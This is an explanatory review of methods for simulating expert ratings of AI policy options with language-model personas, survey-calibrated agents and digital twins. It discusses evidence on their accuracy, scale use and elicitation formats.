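# Simulating expert ratings of policy options with survey-calibrated AI agents

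## Expert ratings of policy options and the idea of simulating them

An expert rating of a policy option is a score that a specialist gives to a proposed measure, such as a tax, a safety audit or a retraining programme. The score may express support for the measure or a judgement of its likely effectiveness or feasibility. Researchers collect such ratings when a decision is coming and nobody can simply try the options out. Some researchers now try to simulate the ratings by instructing a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer as an expert would, often giving it data on real experts. A model in this role is a simulated rater.

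### How a panel rates options

In most surveys of this kind, researchers draw up a list of options and ask a panel of experts to rate each one on a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers ranging, for example, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then convert the answers to numbers and average them for each option.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does as well as people or better at most kinds of mental work. They wrote 50 statements about what these "AGI labs" should do, invited 92 experts and received 51 responses. Respondents could rate a statement from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree") or choose "I don't know". The median respondent took 11 minutes.

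A majority of the panel supported 49 of the 50 statements, and the mean rating across all 50 was 1.39. Assessing a model's risks before release and testing it for dangerous capabilities both averaged 1.9. Notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model scored lowest, at 0.4, which is still on the positive side of the scale.

People can agree that a policy should be adopted for different reasons. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts a narrower question, whether a given measure would reduce a given risk. They paired 27 measures with four risks that the EU's AI Act covers (disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and discrimination), which makes 108 ratings per person. Respondents could also mark a measure as "not feasible",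 but at least 91% judged each one feasible. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Agreement on filtering a model's inputs and outputs varied more, from 51% to 84%, so an expert rating of filtering is meaningful only for a specified risk. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The scores therefore describe measures under good enforcement, which is a generous assumption.

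The most elaborate recent example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. The Clark Center has polled its standing panel of leading economists on whether they agree with general propositions about AI, but this survey also collected numerical forecasts. Respondents estimated how six policies would affect growth and employment, then answered yes, no or unsure to whether each should go ahead.

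Among economists, 71.8% backed retraining support for workers whom automation displaces, and 62.3% backed more generous unemployment insurance. Only 13.7% backed a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public, and 56.8% of economists opposed it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Yet the economists expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy on the list. A simulated rater that inferred support from predicted effect, or the reverse, would therefore have badly misjudged the economists' views on the job guarantee.

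In the Delphi method, a panel of experts rates anonymously, sees the group's answers and reasons, and rates again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts, though on risks rather than policies. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser variant, the Policy Delphi, to study European AI governance. Respondents judged separately how probable and how desirable various developments were. They thought the directions they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were comparatively unlikely to happen.

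### Who answers, and what they answer about

Average ratings depend on who is on the panel and which statements they rate. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators examine the Schuett survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both rated the work highly but had doubts about selection. One suspected that the sample leaned towards people who already favoured strict safety norms, and pointed out that more than 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. The other noted that the statements came partly from practices the labs already followed or had planned. Agreement with the statements is less informative if labs supplied both some of the statements and many of the respondents.

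The first evaluator also asked whether respondents would still support outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases. This looks like the most damaging criticism for anyone choosing between policies, since that choice is mostly about what to give up. Schuett and colleagues themselves suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. In their survey of economists, Karger and colleagues attached a price to every policy (a 0.5% value-added tax for the job guarantee), and support ranged from 13.7% to 71.8%. The topics and panels differ too much for a clean test, but this pattern is what one would expect if stating prices makes people more selective.

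### Why researchers want a substitute

Ratings like these are slow and expensive to collect. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. At that rate, expert fees alone come to roughly $118,000 for opinions on six policies and a set of economic forecasts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with specialists who may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

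The ratings also reflect the time when they were collected. The experts who answered Uuk and colleagues' survey in 2024 probably had models like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in mind, and there is rarely money to reconvene a panel when the technology changes.

Some experts are very hard to reach. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues wanted the views of staff in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's networks for attacks. These people are overworked and bound by confidentiality, and the researchers ended up with six. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists and got 22 answers in the first round, two of them from industry, and 19 in the second, one from industry. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) argues that small, hand-picked groups can also produce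 a consensus that reflects group dynamics rather than the range of expert opinion. It proposes having a single language model play the whole panel, which is cheap but seems an unlikely way to widen the range of opinion.

There are far more AI policy options than the surveys above covered. Those surveys included 50, 27 and 6 options, while Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, assembled a dataset of 1,260 AI policies. Uuk and colleagues started from 37 measures and cut the list before their main survey. Schuett and colleagues invited respondents to name missing practices and received 50 more, as many as they had started with, and the panel never rated them. A simulated rater could score all of these options in an afternoon, but it is unclear whether the scores would be meaningful. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants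 were keen to see a substitute for human elicitation assessed, though some worried about how little evidence supported it.

### Silicon samples

A language model is a probability distribution over the next piece of text given the text so far, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token, meaning a word or part of a word. Software generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from this distribution and adding it to the text. Researchers can change the probability of each answer by changing the text that comes before it. One way is to begin the prompt with a persona, a description of a person that covers details such as role, background and views. Even a crude persona can make a large difference. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on a round of the European Social Survey in which adding only a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country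 averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

In *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues turned this into a survey method. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of participants in large US surveys, including three waves of the American National Election Studies, using the person's recorded ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. They then gave each backstory to OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, along with the tasks that the human participant had completed. They called the result a silicon sample.

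The backstories correct a specific fault. The people who write the internet do not mirror the electorate, so a model with no persona mixes backgrounds in the wrong proportions. Write V for a vote and B for a background. Argyle and colleagues draw the backgrounds from a representative survey and compute

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P_survey(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The survey supplies the right mix of people, but the model still has to supply P(V | B), the way people of a given background vote, and the method works only if the model gets that right. Argyle and colleagues call this property algorithmic fidelity and say that researchers must check it for each subject and each group. In one of their checks, 2,873 people read short word lists describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by humans and some by GPT-3. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists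 to be human-written.

An economic version of the idea appeared at about the same time in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning 2026), first drafted in 2023. Horton and his colleagues call the language model *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. Researchers can give it preferences and information, put it in a situation and see what it does. In one experiment, they told GPT-4 that a hardware store had raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, and varied the new price and the model's persona, from socialist to libertarian. Left-wing personas judged the increase more harshly, and the model generally judged larger increases less fair. The experiments took minutes and cost almost nothing. The researchers see them mainly as pilot studies and insist that findings about humans still need to be confirmed with human subjects.

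Neither project simulated a panel of policy specialists, whose views are harder to predict than votes. A vote follows closely from party and ideology, which the backstories stated outright, but profession alone does not predict an economist's view of a tax on computing power. Karger and colleagues found that, at least for the economic forecasts, differences between their groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. Personas that contain little more than a job title cannot reproduce that disagreement.

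### Survey-calibrated raters and what they inherit

Researchers can give the model more than a job title by using real people's recorded survey answers. They build a survey-calibrated rater from these answers or adjust it to match them. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) supports this approach, finding that simulations are most reliable when they draw on data from the same survey. It also finds that polling many models is no replacement for asking people.

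A digital twin goes further and models one person, usually from that person's earlier answers. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced their subjects' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, 85% as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Because the score is relative to the subjects' own consistency, an agent that scores 85% for a person who repeats 80% of their answers gets 68% of the answers right.

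Agents calibrated to a survey reproduce the views of the people who answered it, so their ratings depend on the mix of respondents. In Schuett's survey, the statement that AGI labs should scrutinise one another got an average rating of 1.2 from 25 lab employees, 0.3 from 13 academics and 0.2 from 13 people in civil society. The overall mean is 0.7. Without the lab employees, it drops to about 0.25. Groups this small also differ by chance, and the survey found no statistically significant difference between groups on any single statement. Agents that copied all 51 respondents would report 0.7 as the expert view, and their output would not show how much of that rating came from employees of the labs that would be scrutinised.

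Weighting can correct some of this. The economists who answered the survey by Karger and colleagues were younger, less experienced, more often male and more European than those invited, and only two belonged to the "well-known" group that included Nobel laureates. The researchers reweighted the answers by experience and continent, with little effect on the main results. But weighting works only for recorded traits, and only when enough people with those traits replied. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, people from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% (six people) of those who answered, so a simulated industry expert built from that survey would be based on those six people's answers.

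A survey's choice of statements also affects the agents built from it. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings that Schuett and colleagues collected expressed disagreement, so an agent built from such data has very few examples of experts rejecting something. A rater that agreed with all 50 statements would match the majority on 49 of them, so it could look accurate without having any judgement, and it might well approve a bad option just as readily.

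### One answer, an average or a spread

A simulation of expert ratings can try to predict any of three things. The first is y_ij, the rating that expert i gives to option j, which is what a digital twin is meant to predict. The second is the panel's average rating for option j, the mean of y_ij over all the experts. The third is the distribution of ratings for option j, the share of experts who choose each point on the scale.

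Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, 37.4% of the economists supported universal basic income, 38.2% opposed it and 24.4% were unsure. If support counts as 1, unsure as 0 and opposition as −1, the average is −0.008. A simulator that answered "unsure" for every economist would miss the average by less than a hundredth of a point, but it would be wrong about three economists in four and would hide that the profession is split almost evenly between support and opposition. A simulator could also get all three shares exactly right while assigning the opinions to the wrong economists. The published result would then be correct, but the digital twins of individual economists would be useless.

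Current models are especially poor at reproducing the spread of ratings. The usual procedure treats each call to the model as one draw from the population and adds up the draws. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that picked the same answer in all 200 such calls, but gave the correct 70 to 30 split when asked in a single call to describe the distribution.

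Researchers do not always say which target they are aiming for, but Argyle and colleagues claimed to match the answers of groups and said this did not imply that they could simulate a specific individual. Giarimpampa and colleagues tested the targets separately, comparing simulated security staff with their six real counterparts and then, in another setting, with the published totals of larger practitioner surveys. Which target matters depends on the use. Good averages are enough for someone who only wants to rank fifty options. But a Policy Delphi like the one Ojanen and colleagues ran is meant to map disagreement, so a simulator with perfect averages and no spread would not help.

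## Turning survey answers into a rater agent

Researchers usually start with a general-purpose language model and add human data, whether they want to simulate a panel's average rating, the spread of its ratings or one expert's rating. They can put the data in the prompt, or they can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on survey answers so that its weights change. The data can range from a job title to thousands of recorded answers, and adding more doesn't reliably improve the ratings.

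### A bare role prompt

The simplest agent uses no survey data. Its prompt is one sentence, such as "You are an expert economist", followed by the policy option and the answer scale. The sentence moves the model's answer towards what economists tend to write in its training text, which is a reasonable way to guess how the profession leans on a familiar question. It cannot reproduce differences between individual economists, because every simulated economist gets the same prompt.

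Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer a way to measure this. They split each answer into two parts,

y_ij = m_j + d_ij,

where m_j is the average human answer to question j and d_ij is how far person i's answer lies from that average. If economists rate an audit rule 3.8 on average and one of them gives it a 2, that economist's deviation is −1.8. The researchers subtracted the human average from both the real answers and the simulated ones, then computed the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations. A score of 0 means that the model cannot tell who is above the average and who is below it. In a collection of studies with 1,728 participants (ordinary survey respondents, not experts), GPT-4.1 with an empty persona scored 0.10%.

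### Background facts

The next step is to give the model a persona with facts such as employer, field, degree and years of experience. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) gathered such facts by hand for real forecasters and added the economic data available at the time. The model combines these facts with any associations in its training text, such as one between working at a bank and worrying about inflation. Such an agent can plausibly predict differences between groups.

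Demographic information predicts much less about individuals. Adding it raised the score in the test by Ahn and colleagues from 0.10% to 2.19%. Demographics look far better on other measures. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes results for the agents built from interviews, on a scale where 1 means predicting people's answers as well as people reproduced them two weeks later. Agents given only demographics scored 0.74, and agents given the interview scored 0.83. Most of that 0.74 probably comes from questions that most people answer alike, where any sensible guess does well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality scores, found that models with low average error often just predicted scores near the population average.

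### The expert's own earlier answers

A digital twin needs something the person actually said. In the simplest version, researchers paste the expert's earlier ratings into the prompt and ask for one more. Here is a complete invented example, for an expert who rated six policy items and now faces a seventh:

> Rate statement 7 below as the person described here would, whatever you think of the policy yourself.
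>
> Background: economist at a public university in the United States; doctorate in economics; 14 years of experience; studies labour markets and regulation.
>
> This person rated six statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).
>
> 1. AI companies should assess the risks of a model before they release it. Rating: 2
> 2. AI companies should report serious safety incidents to a government agency. Rating: 2
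> 3. Independent auditors should examine the most capable models before release. Rating: 1
> 4. Companies should need a government licence to train the most capable models. Rating: −1
> 5. Governments should tax the computing power that companies use to train models. Rating: −2
> 6. Governments should pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Rating: 1
>
> Statement 7: AI companies should have to carry insurance that covers harm their models cause to other people.
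>
> Reply with one number only: −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2.

The six ratings average 0.5, so this economist is mildly favourable overall, but likes checks and disclosure and dislikes permits and taxes. Compulsory insurance resembles an audit because it imposes an outside check without a permit, which points to a 1. But it also raises the cost of building models, as the tax does, which points to a −1. The model's answer depends on which resemblance it gives more weight, and the prompt doesn't settle that. An agent like this can plausibly predict ratings of options close to the ones the expert has already rated. Researchers can check this by hiding statement 6 (making it a held-out option), asking the agent to rate it, and comparing the answer with the expert's real rating.

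With six answers there is little to decide about layout, but with several hundred the researcher must choose between pasting in the whole transcript and summarising it. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) tested this choice in a controlled experiment in November 2026. It used 100 people from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 people answered about 500 questions. A language model turned each person's transcript into a profile with three parts: background (who the person is and what they know and believe), decision procedure (how they reason under uncertainty) and evaluation (what they value, including their attitudes to risk and money). Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, then answered questions that had not been used to write the profile. Of the 120 scored items, 80 came from experiments on cognitive biases and 40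 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

The researchers changed one feature at a time where possible. One control was a free-form profile of the same length, written from the same transcript. Another was the three-part profile with its headings deleted. They also varied which parts the profile included and how far the summarising model could go beyond the stated answers. The figures are differences in accuracy across all 120 items, in percentage points.

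| Comparison | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part profile against raw transcript | +1.27 | +1.19 |
| Three-part profile against free-form profile | +1.05 | +0.57 (not significant) |
| Headings kept against headings deleted | +0.52 (not significant) | −0.31 (not significant) |
| More inference against direct evidence only | +0.06 to +0.83 (not significant) | +0.11 to +0.27 (not significant) |
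| Adding evaluation to the other two parts | +1.44 | +1.22 |
| Adding decision procedure to the other two parts | +0.59 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |

A structured summary beat the full transcript by a little over one point, and nearly all of the gain came from recording what the person values. The gain is less solid than it looks because it is concentrated in the 40 shopping items, which make up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 underlying tasks equally, the only overall advantage that remained was the one over the raw transcript on GPT-5.4 mini. Adding the evaluation part lowered accuracy on a sunk-cost task by 7.35 points on one model and 11.40 on the other. On the false-consensus task, which looks closest to rating policies, it changed accuracy by only 0.24 and 0.60 points. For policy raters, these results suggest that a summary will probably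 do no harm and will shorten the prompt, but they give no reason to expect a large improvement from careful formatting.

### Prior expectations and retrieved knowledge

An agent can also have modules that supply different kinds of information. The most detailed example for experts is *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents* (Lin, Sun and Yan, 2025). The first draft, in May 2025, had 435 expert agents and 6,032 household agents. The experts' main module looked up professional knowledge, while the households had modules for personal characteristics and prior expectations. Prior expectations mattered most. A revision later that year gave the experts a module for prior expectations too and cut the number of expert agents to 137.

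The revised agents draw on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey. Its forecasts are anonymous, but its reports thank most participants by name, so the researchers could look up 47 professional profiles. A language model rewrote each profile as a paragraph of about 500 words without names or dates, then invented 90 more in the same style. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 137 profiles a forecast from the survey. An agent's career and forecast therefore usually come from different people, and the career is often fictional, so no agent is a digital twin of a real forecaster.

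The researchers gave each agent its expert's forecast as two coarse statements, saying whether the expert expected prices and unemployment to go up, stay constant or go down. For the knowledge module, a model wrote five search queries suited to each expert's background. Software collected the top ten results for each query within a set period, cut the documents into chunks and passed the most relevant ones to the agent. The instructions also gave each agent one of five levels of confidence, telling confident agents to rely on their prior expectations and unsure ones to give more weight to the search results. The researchers also randomly varied the settings that control how much chance affects the model's word choices, to stand in for differences between people that they could not record.

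The agents then took a survey that Andre and colleagues had given to human experts and households. In one question, respondents forecast unemployment and inflation a year ahead, first assuming that oil stayed at its current price of $54 a barrel, then assuming that the price unexpectedly rose by $30. The difference between the two forecasts is the expert's estimate of the oil shock's effect. Other questions covered government spending, interest rates and income tax. Lin and colleagues compared the histograms of human and simulated answers, and the correlation between the two shapes was around 0.8 in most cases and never below 0.5.

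They also removed the components one at a time. The match with human forecasts worsened most when they removed the prior expectations or the opening instructions, which set the role, the task and the rules for using the modules. Removing the knowledge module affected the reasons more. Without it, the expert agents referred less often to economic models and never mentioned the central bank in their explanations.

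The researchers scored how much those explanations varied in meaning within each set, from 0 (all alike) to 1. The table gives the average of their four scores for the expert questions.

| Who answered | Diversity of explanations |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.57 |
| Full expert agents | 0.38 |
| Without knowledge module | 0.37 |
| Without random variation in settings | 0.36 |
| Without prior expectations | 0.32 |
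| Without professional background | 0.31 |
| Without opening instructions | 0.29 |
| Opening instructions only | 0.23 |

The full design closes about two-fifths of the gap between a bare prompt and real experts, and the web search contributes almost none of that. This is a bit surprising because each agent had its own queries and documents. Perhaps the documents mostly contained textbook economics that the model would have produced anyway.

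As a robustness check, Lin and colleagues ran the oil question 20 times, each time shuffling which professional profile went with which forecast, and found no significant difference between the 20 distributions of answers. This is reassuring for anyone who wants the distribution. It also suggests that the pairing of career and opinion that distinguishes one expert from another had little effect on the result.

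For policy ratings, the expert's forecast of what a measure would do would take the place of the prior expectation, and the knowledge module would look up evidence on the measure. A search might also find the published survey that the researchers are trying to predict, so it is important to limit the search to an earlier period. Such an agent could plausibly predict how a group of experts would react to a new option in a field they know. Lin and colleagues recommend their agents for pilot studies and as a supplement to human surveys, not as a replacement.

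### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning takes the most human data. Researchers turn the survey into training examples, each with a question, a description of the respondent and the answer that the person gave, and adjust the model's weights to make the recorded answers more probable. In the usual form, training minimises

−log p(answer | question, respondent),

added up over all examples. Another form trains on groups. For each question and group, it minimises the gap between the human distribution of answers, p, and the model's distribution, q, measured as Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)] over the possible answers a. This trains the model towards the right spread of answers directly.

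In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) compared both forms of fine-tuning with prompting. They asked four models, three of them with only seven or eight billion weights, to reproduce the average answer to one question about diet and two about economic and political opinions. The average error was 56% of the true value with demographic prompts and 51% with personas that a model had written from people's past answers. Fine-tuning on earlier waves of the same survey reduced the error to 35%, but fine-tuning on a separate collection of 3,229 opinion questions, with answers broken down by 22 groups, raised it to 86%. All four methods did worse on average than a crude baseline that used random answers for the opinion questions and the previous day's answers for diet, which was off by 24%. The models are small by current standards, and the errors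 varied a lot between questions, but the results still count against simulation without any correction. Krsteski and colleagues advise using most of a small human sample to correct the estimates instead of to fine-tune the model.

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers vary almost as much as people's while making it worse at predicting what each person thinks. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's earlier survey answers. Fine-tuning raised the spread of its answers to a typical question from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the share of the variation in people's question-specific views that it recovered fell from 4.31% to 1.71%, and its average error in estimating the mean answer to each question rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

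A further difficulty is that a policy rater has to answer new questions. Ahn and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.57% of individual deviations in those experiments but 0.73% in 40 others left out of training, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77%. Expert surveys offer much less to train on. A model fine-tuned on the survey by Schuett and colleagues could plausibly reproduce the panel's answers to the 50 statements, but it would probably do poorly on a new statement.

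### Why more about a person can add so little

In one test, an empty persona scored 0.10% and a persona with demographics scored 2.19%. Using the full record of a person's earlier surveys, including personality measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences, raised the score to only 4.44%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

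In Twin-2K-500, people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could check whether people answered at random, which would leave little to predict. They found that 61.2% of the variation around the question averages was stable. Of this, 6.4 percentage points reflected a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others. The other 54.8 points were specific to the combination of person and question, as when somebody who is ordinary in most respects strongly dislikes one particular measure. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it.

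A general description of a person helps only with questions related to that description. On ten items about support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 points of question-specific variation, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other items. This is encouraging for simulated policy ratings, but the respondents were members of the public, and it's not obvious that any background variable predicts whether an expert thinks AI companies should carry insurance.

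The model may also be using the records badly. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model, a ridge regression, to the same records and got 9.00%, where the language model got 4.44%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the regression also learned from other people's answers to the target question, which don't exist for an option nobody has rated. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as knowing which earlier answers matter for a given question and in which direction they should move the prediction. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not settled which kinds of personal history are useful for this.

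For experts there is a further reason. *Simulating the SPF* (2025), a set of slides on simulated forecasters, treats a forecast as

forecast = f(x, z) + Δ,

where x is the public data, z is what forecasters know that researchers cannot observe, and Δ is personal bias. Background characteristics help with Δ. They don't supply z, so the researchers used the previous survey's median forecast as a stand-in for it.

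The same goes for the invented economist. Two economists could have the same background and the same six ratings but different views of insurers. One has studied insurance markets and thinks that insurers cannot price a kind of accident that has never happened, so compulsory cover would be either unobtainable or meaningless. The other thinks that insurers would inspect AI companies more competently than a government agency could. They might rate statement 7 at −1 and 2, but their prompts would be identical. More questions about age, personality or career would probably not distinguish them, but one question about what they expect insurers to do might. For forecasts, last quarter's median can stand in for some of this missing knowledge, but a new policy option has no earlier median to use. Researchers who plan to build agents from a survey would therefore do well to ask experts for their reasons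 as well as their ratings.

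## Getting a numerical rating out of an agent

The prompt for the invented economist ended with a request for a single number between −2 and 2. Researchers can also ask for a probability for each point on the scale, or for a written opinion that they convert to a score. This choice can change the rating even when the model, persona and policy option stay the same.

### Wording, option order and temperature

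Suppose that when a model is about to give its rating, it assigns a probability of 70% to "agree", 20% to "strongly agree" and 10% to "uncertain". Even parts of the prompt that should make no difference can change these probabilities. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, reports that the labels and order of the answer options affected models' answers to questions from the American Community Survey. When the options were in random order, many models moved towards choosing each one equally often, so some of their apparent opinions came from a tendency to pick a certain label or position. A simple precaution is to ask each question twice, with the scale running in opposite directions, and average the two ratings.

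Rewording the instructions to get more realistic answers can backfire. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had models impersonate consumers and say how likely they were to buy personal care products. Prompting the models to favor ratings near the top of the scale brought the spread of answers slightly closer to that of human answers, but made the ranking of the products worse.

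Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. It turns each probability p into

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1 the example stays at 70%, 20% and 10%. At T = 0.5 it becomes 91%, 7% and 2%, and at T = 2 it becomes 52%, 28% and 20%. At a temperature of 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, so "strongly agree" never appears, although the model gave it a one in five chance.

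Researchers often run the same prompt many times and average the results. This reduces the noise from any single draw, but the variation between runs reflects the model's own randomness, which need not resemble disagreement among experts. Raising the temperature often doesn't help much, because many chat models give the same answer on nearly every call, as the model in the first section did 200 times. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single flight destination produced only two airports. Maier and colleagues found little difference between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5.

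### A number, a distribution or a reason

For the statement about compulsory insurance, the agent could reply "1". It could also state a distribution, such as 5% for −2, 15% for −1, 25% for 0, 40% for 1 and 15% for 2, which averages 0.45. Software could instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to the five numbers before it answers. Or the agent could write a few sentences about insurance, which the same model or another method then converts into a score.

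*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these formats. It tested eight formats on ten open-weight models, which simulated voters and survey respondents in the United States and Germany and produced 32 million answers. Formats that allowed the model to produce only valid answers did best overall. Asking the model to state a distribution of answers gave the best match with the answers of whole groups. Reading the probabilities of the first token, a popular shortcut, did poorly. Asking the model to reason first did not consistently improve results.

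The researchers also tested whether answers stayed consistent after trivial changes to the scale, such as reversing the options or replacing their text with letters. For the larger models, agreement between the versions (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.74 when the model had to choose one valid option, 0.60 for stated distributions and 0.27 for first-token probabilities. The models tested had at most 70 billion weights and mostly answered questions about how people voted, so the ranking of formats may not hold for today's best models rating policies.

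Other tests mostly favour stated distributions. In *SimBench* (2025), they beat first-token probabilities for every model trained to follow instructions. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that a distribution stated in one answer tended to be more accurate than one built up from many single answers, except for models trained specifically on human behaviour. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely tracked repeated answers on a survey of values, but this compares two ways of reading the same model, and both could be equally far from what people think.

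A stated distribution can differ from the choices the same model makes, as *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) points out. It also doesn't show how one person's answers to different questions are related. If an agent reports that 60% of economists support audits and 40% support licences, those figures don't show whether everyone who supports licences also supports audits.

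The format also affects the result when researchers combine agents. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes averaging the agents' stated distributions or having each agent pick one answer and counting the picks. Suppose 100 agents would each assign 70% to "agree" and 30% to "uncertain". Averaging gives a 70–30 split, but if every agent picks its most probable answer, all 100 picks are "agree".

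### The missing "strongly agree"

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models use a rating scale differently from experts. The study gave 885 propositions from the Clark Center's polls of economists to 15 models at temperature 0. The prompt told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked for one of five answers, a reason of one or two sentences and a confidence score.

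| Answer | Economists | Economists, without abstentions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | – | – |

The third column is the fairer comparison, because the prompt did not let the models abstain. Even so, the economists chose "strongly agree" about 160 times as often as the models. Of the five flagship models that Gürdal and Torul list separately, only Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it, in 1.4% of cases.

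Gürdal and Torul suspect that training with human feedback makes models neutral. This fits the top of the scale but not the middle, since the models chose "uncertain" only half as often as the economists and "disagree" much more often. The set-up probably explains part of the gap. At temperature 0, an answer that is always the second most likely never appears. The economists' column also shows individuals, some of whom hold strong views, while a model playing a generic economist may give the profession's typical, milder position. Neither explanation seems enough to bring 16% down to 0.1%.

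The distortion hardly shows in the averages. If "strongly disagree" counts as 1 and "strongly agree" as 5, the economists who answered average 3.51 and the models 3.30. The distortion affects rankings more, because options that economists support enthusiastically and options they find merely acceptable both tend to end up at "agree". Ranking fifty options with such a rater would produce a large tie near the top.

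Maier and colleagues saw a similar pattern at a different point on the scale. When asked directly for a number, the models mostly returned 3, while most human consumers had chosen 4 or 5. The occasional 2s and 4s still ranked the products fairly well. Their correlation with the human ratings was about 80% of the maximum possible given the noise in the human answers.

### Semantic similarity rating

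Maier and colleagues concluded that the problem came from asking for a number, and proposed semantic similarity rating instead. The agent gives its opinion in words, and software finds the point on the scale closest in meaning. Gürdal and Torul have their own version of this method.

1. The model explains its view of the proposition in one or two sentences.
2. For each of the five answers, the researchers obtain a reference statement, a short justification typical of someone who would give that answer.
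3. An embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, converts the explanation into a vector e and the reference statements into vectors r₁ to r₅.
4. Software computes the cosine similarity between the explanation and each reference statement, s_k = (e · r_k) / (|e| |r_k|).
5. A softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into probabilities, gives each answer the probability π_k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), with T = 0.01.
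6. The expected vote is v = Σ_k k · π_k, where k runs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

The T in step 5 is a separate setting from the model's own temperature, though it works in a similar way.

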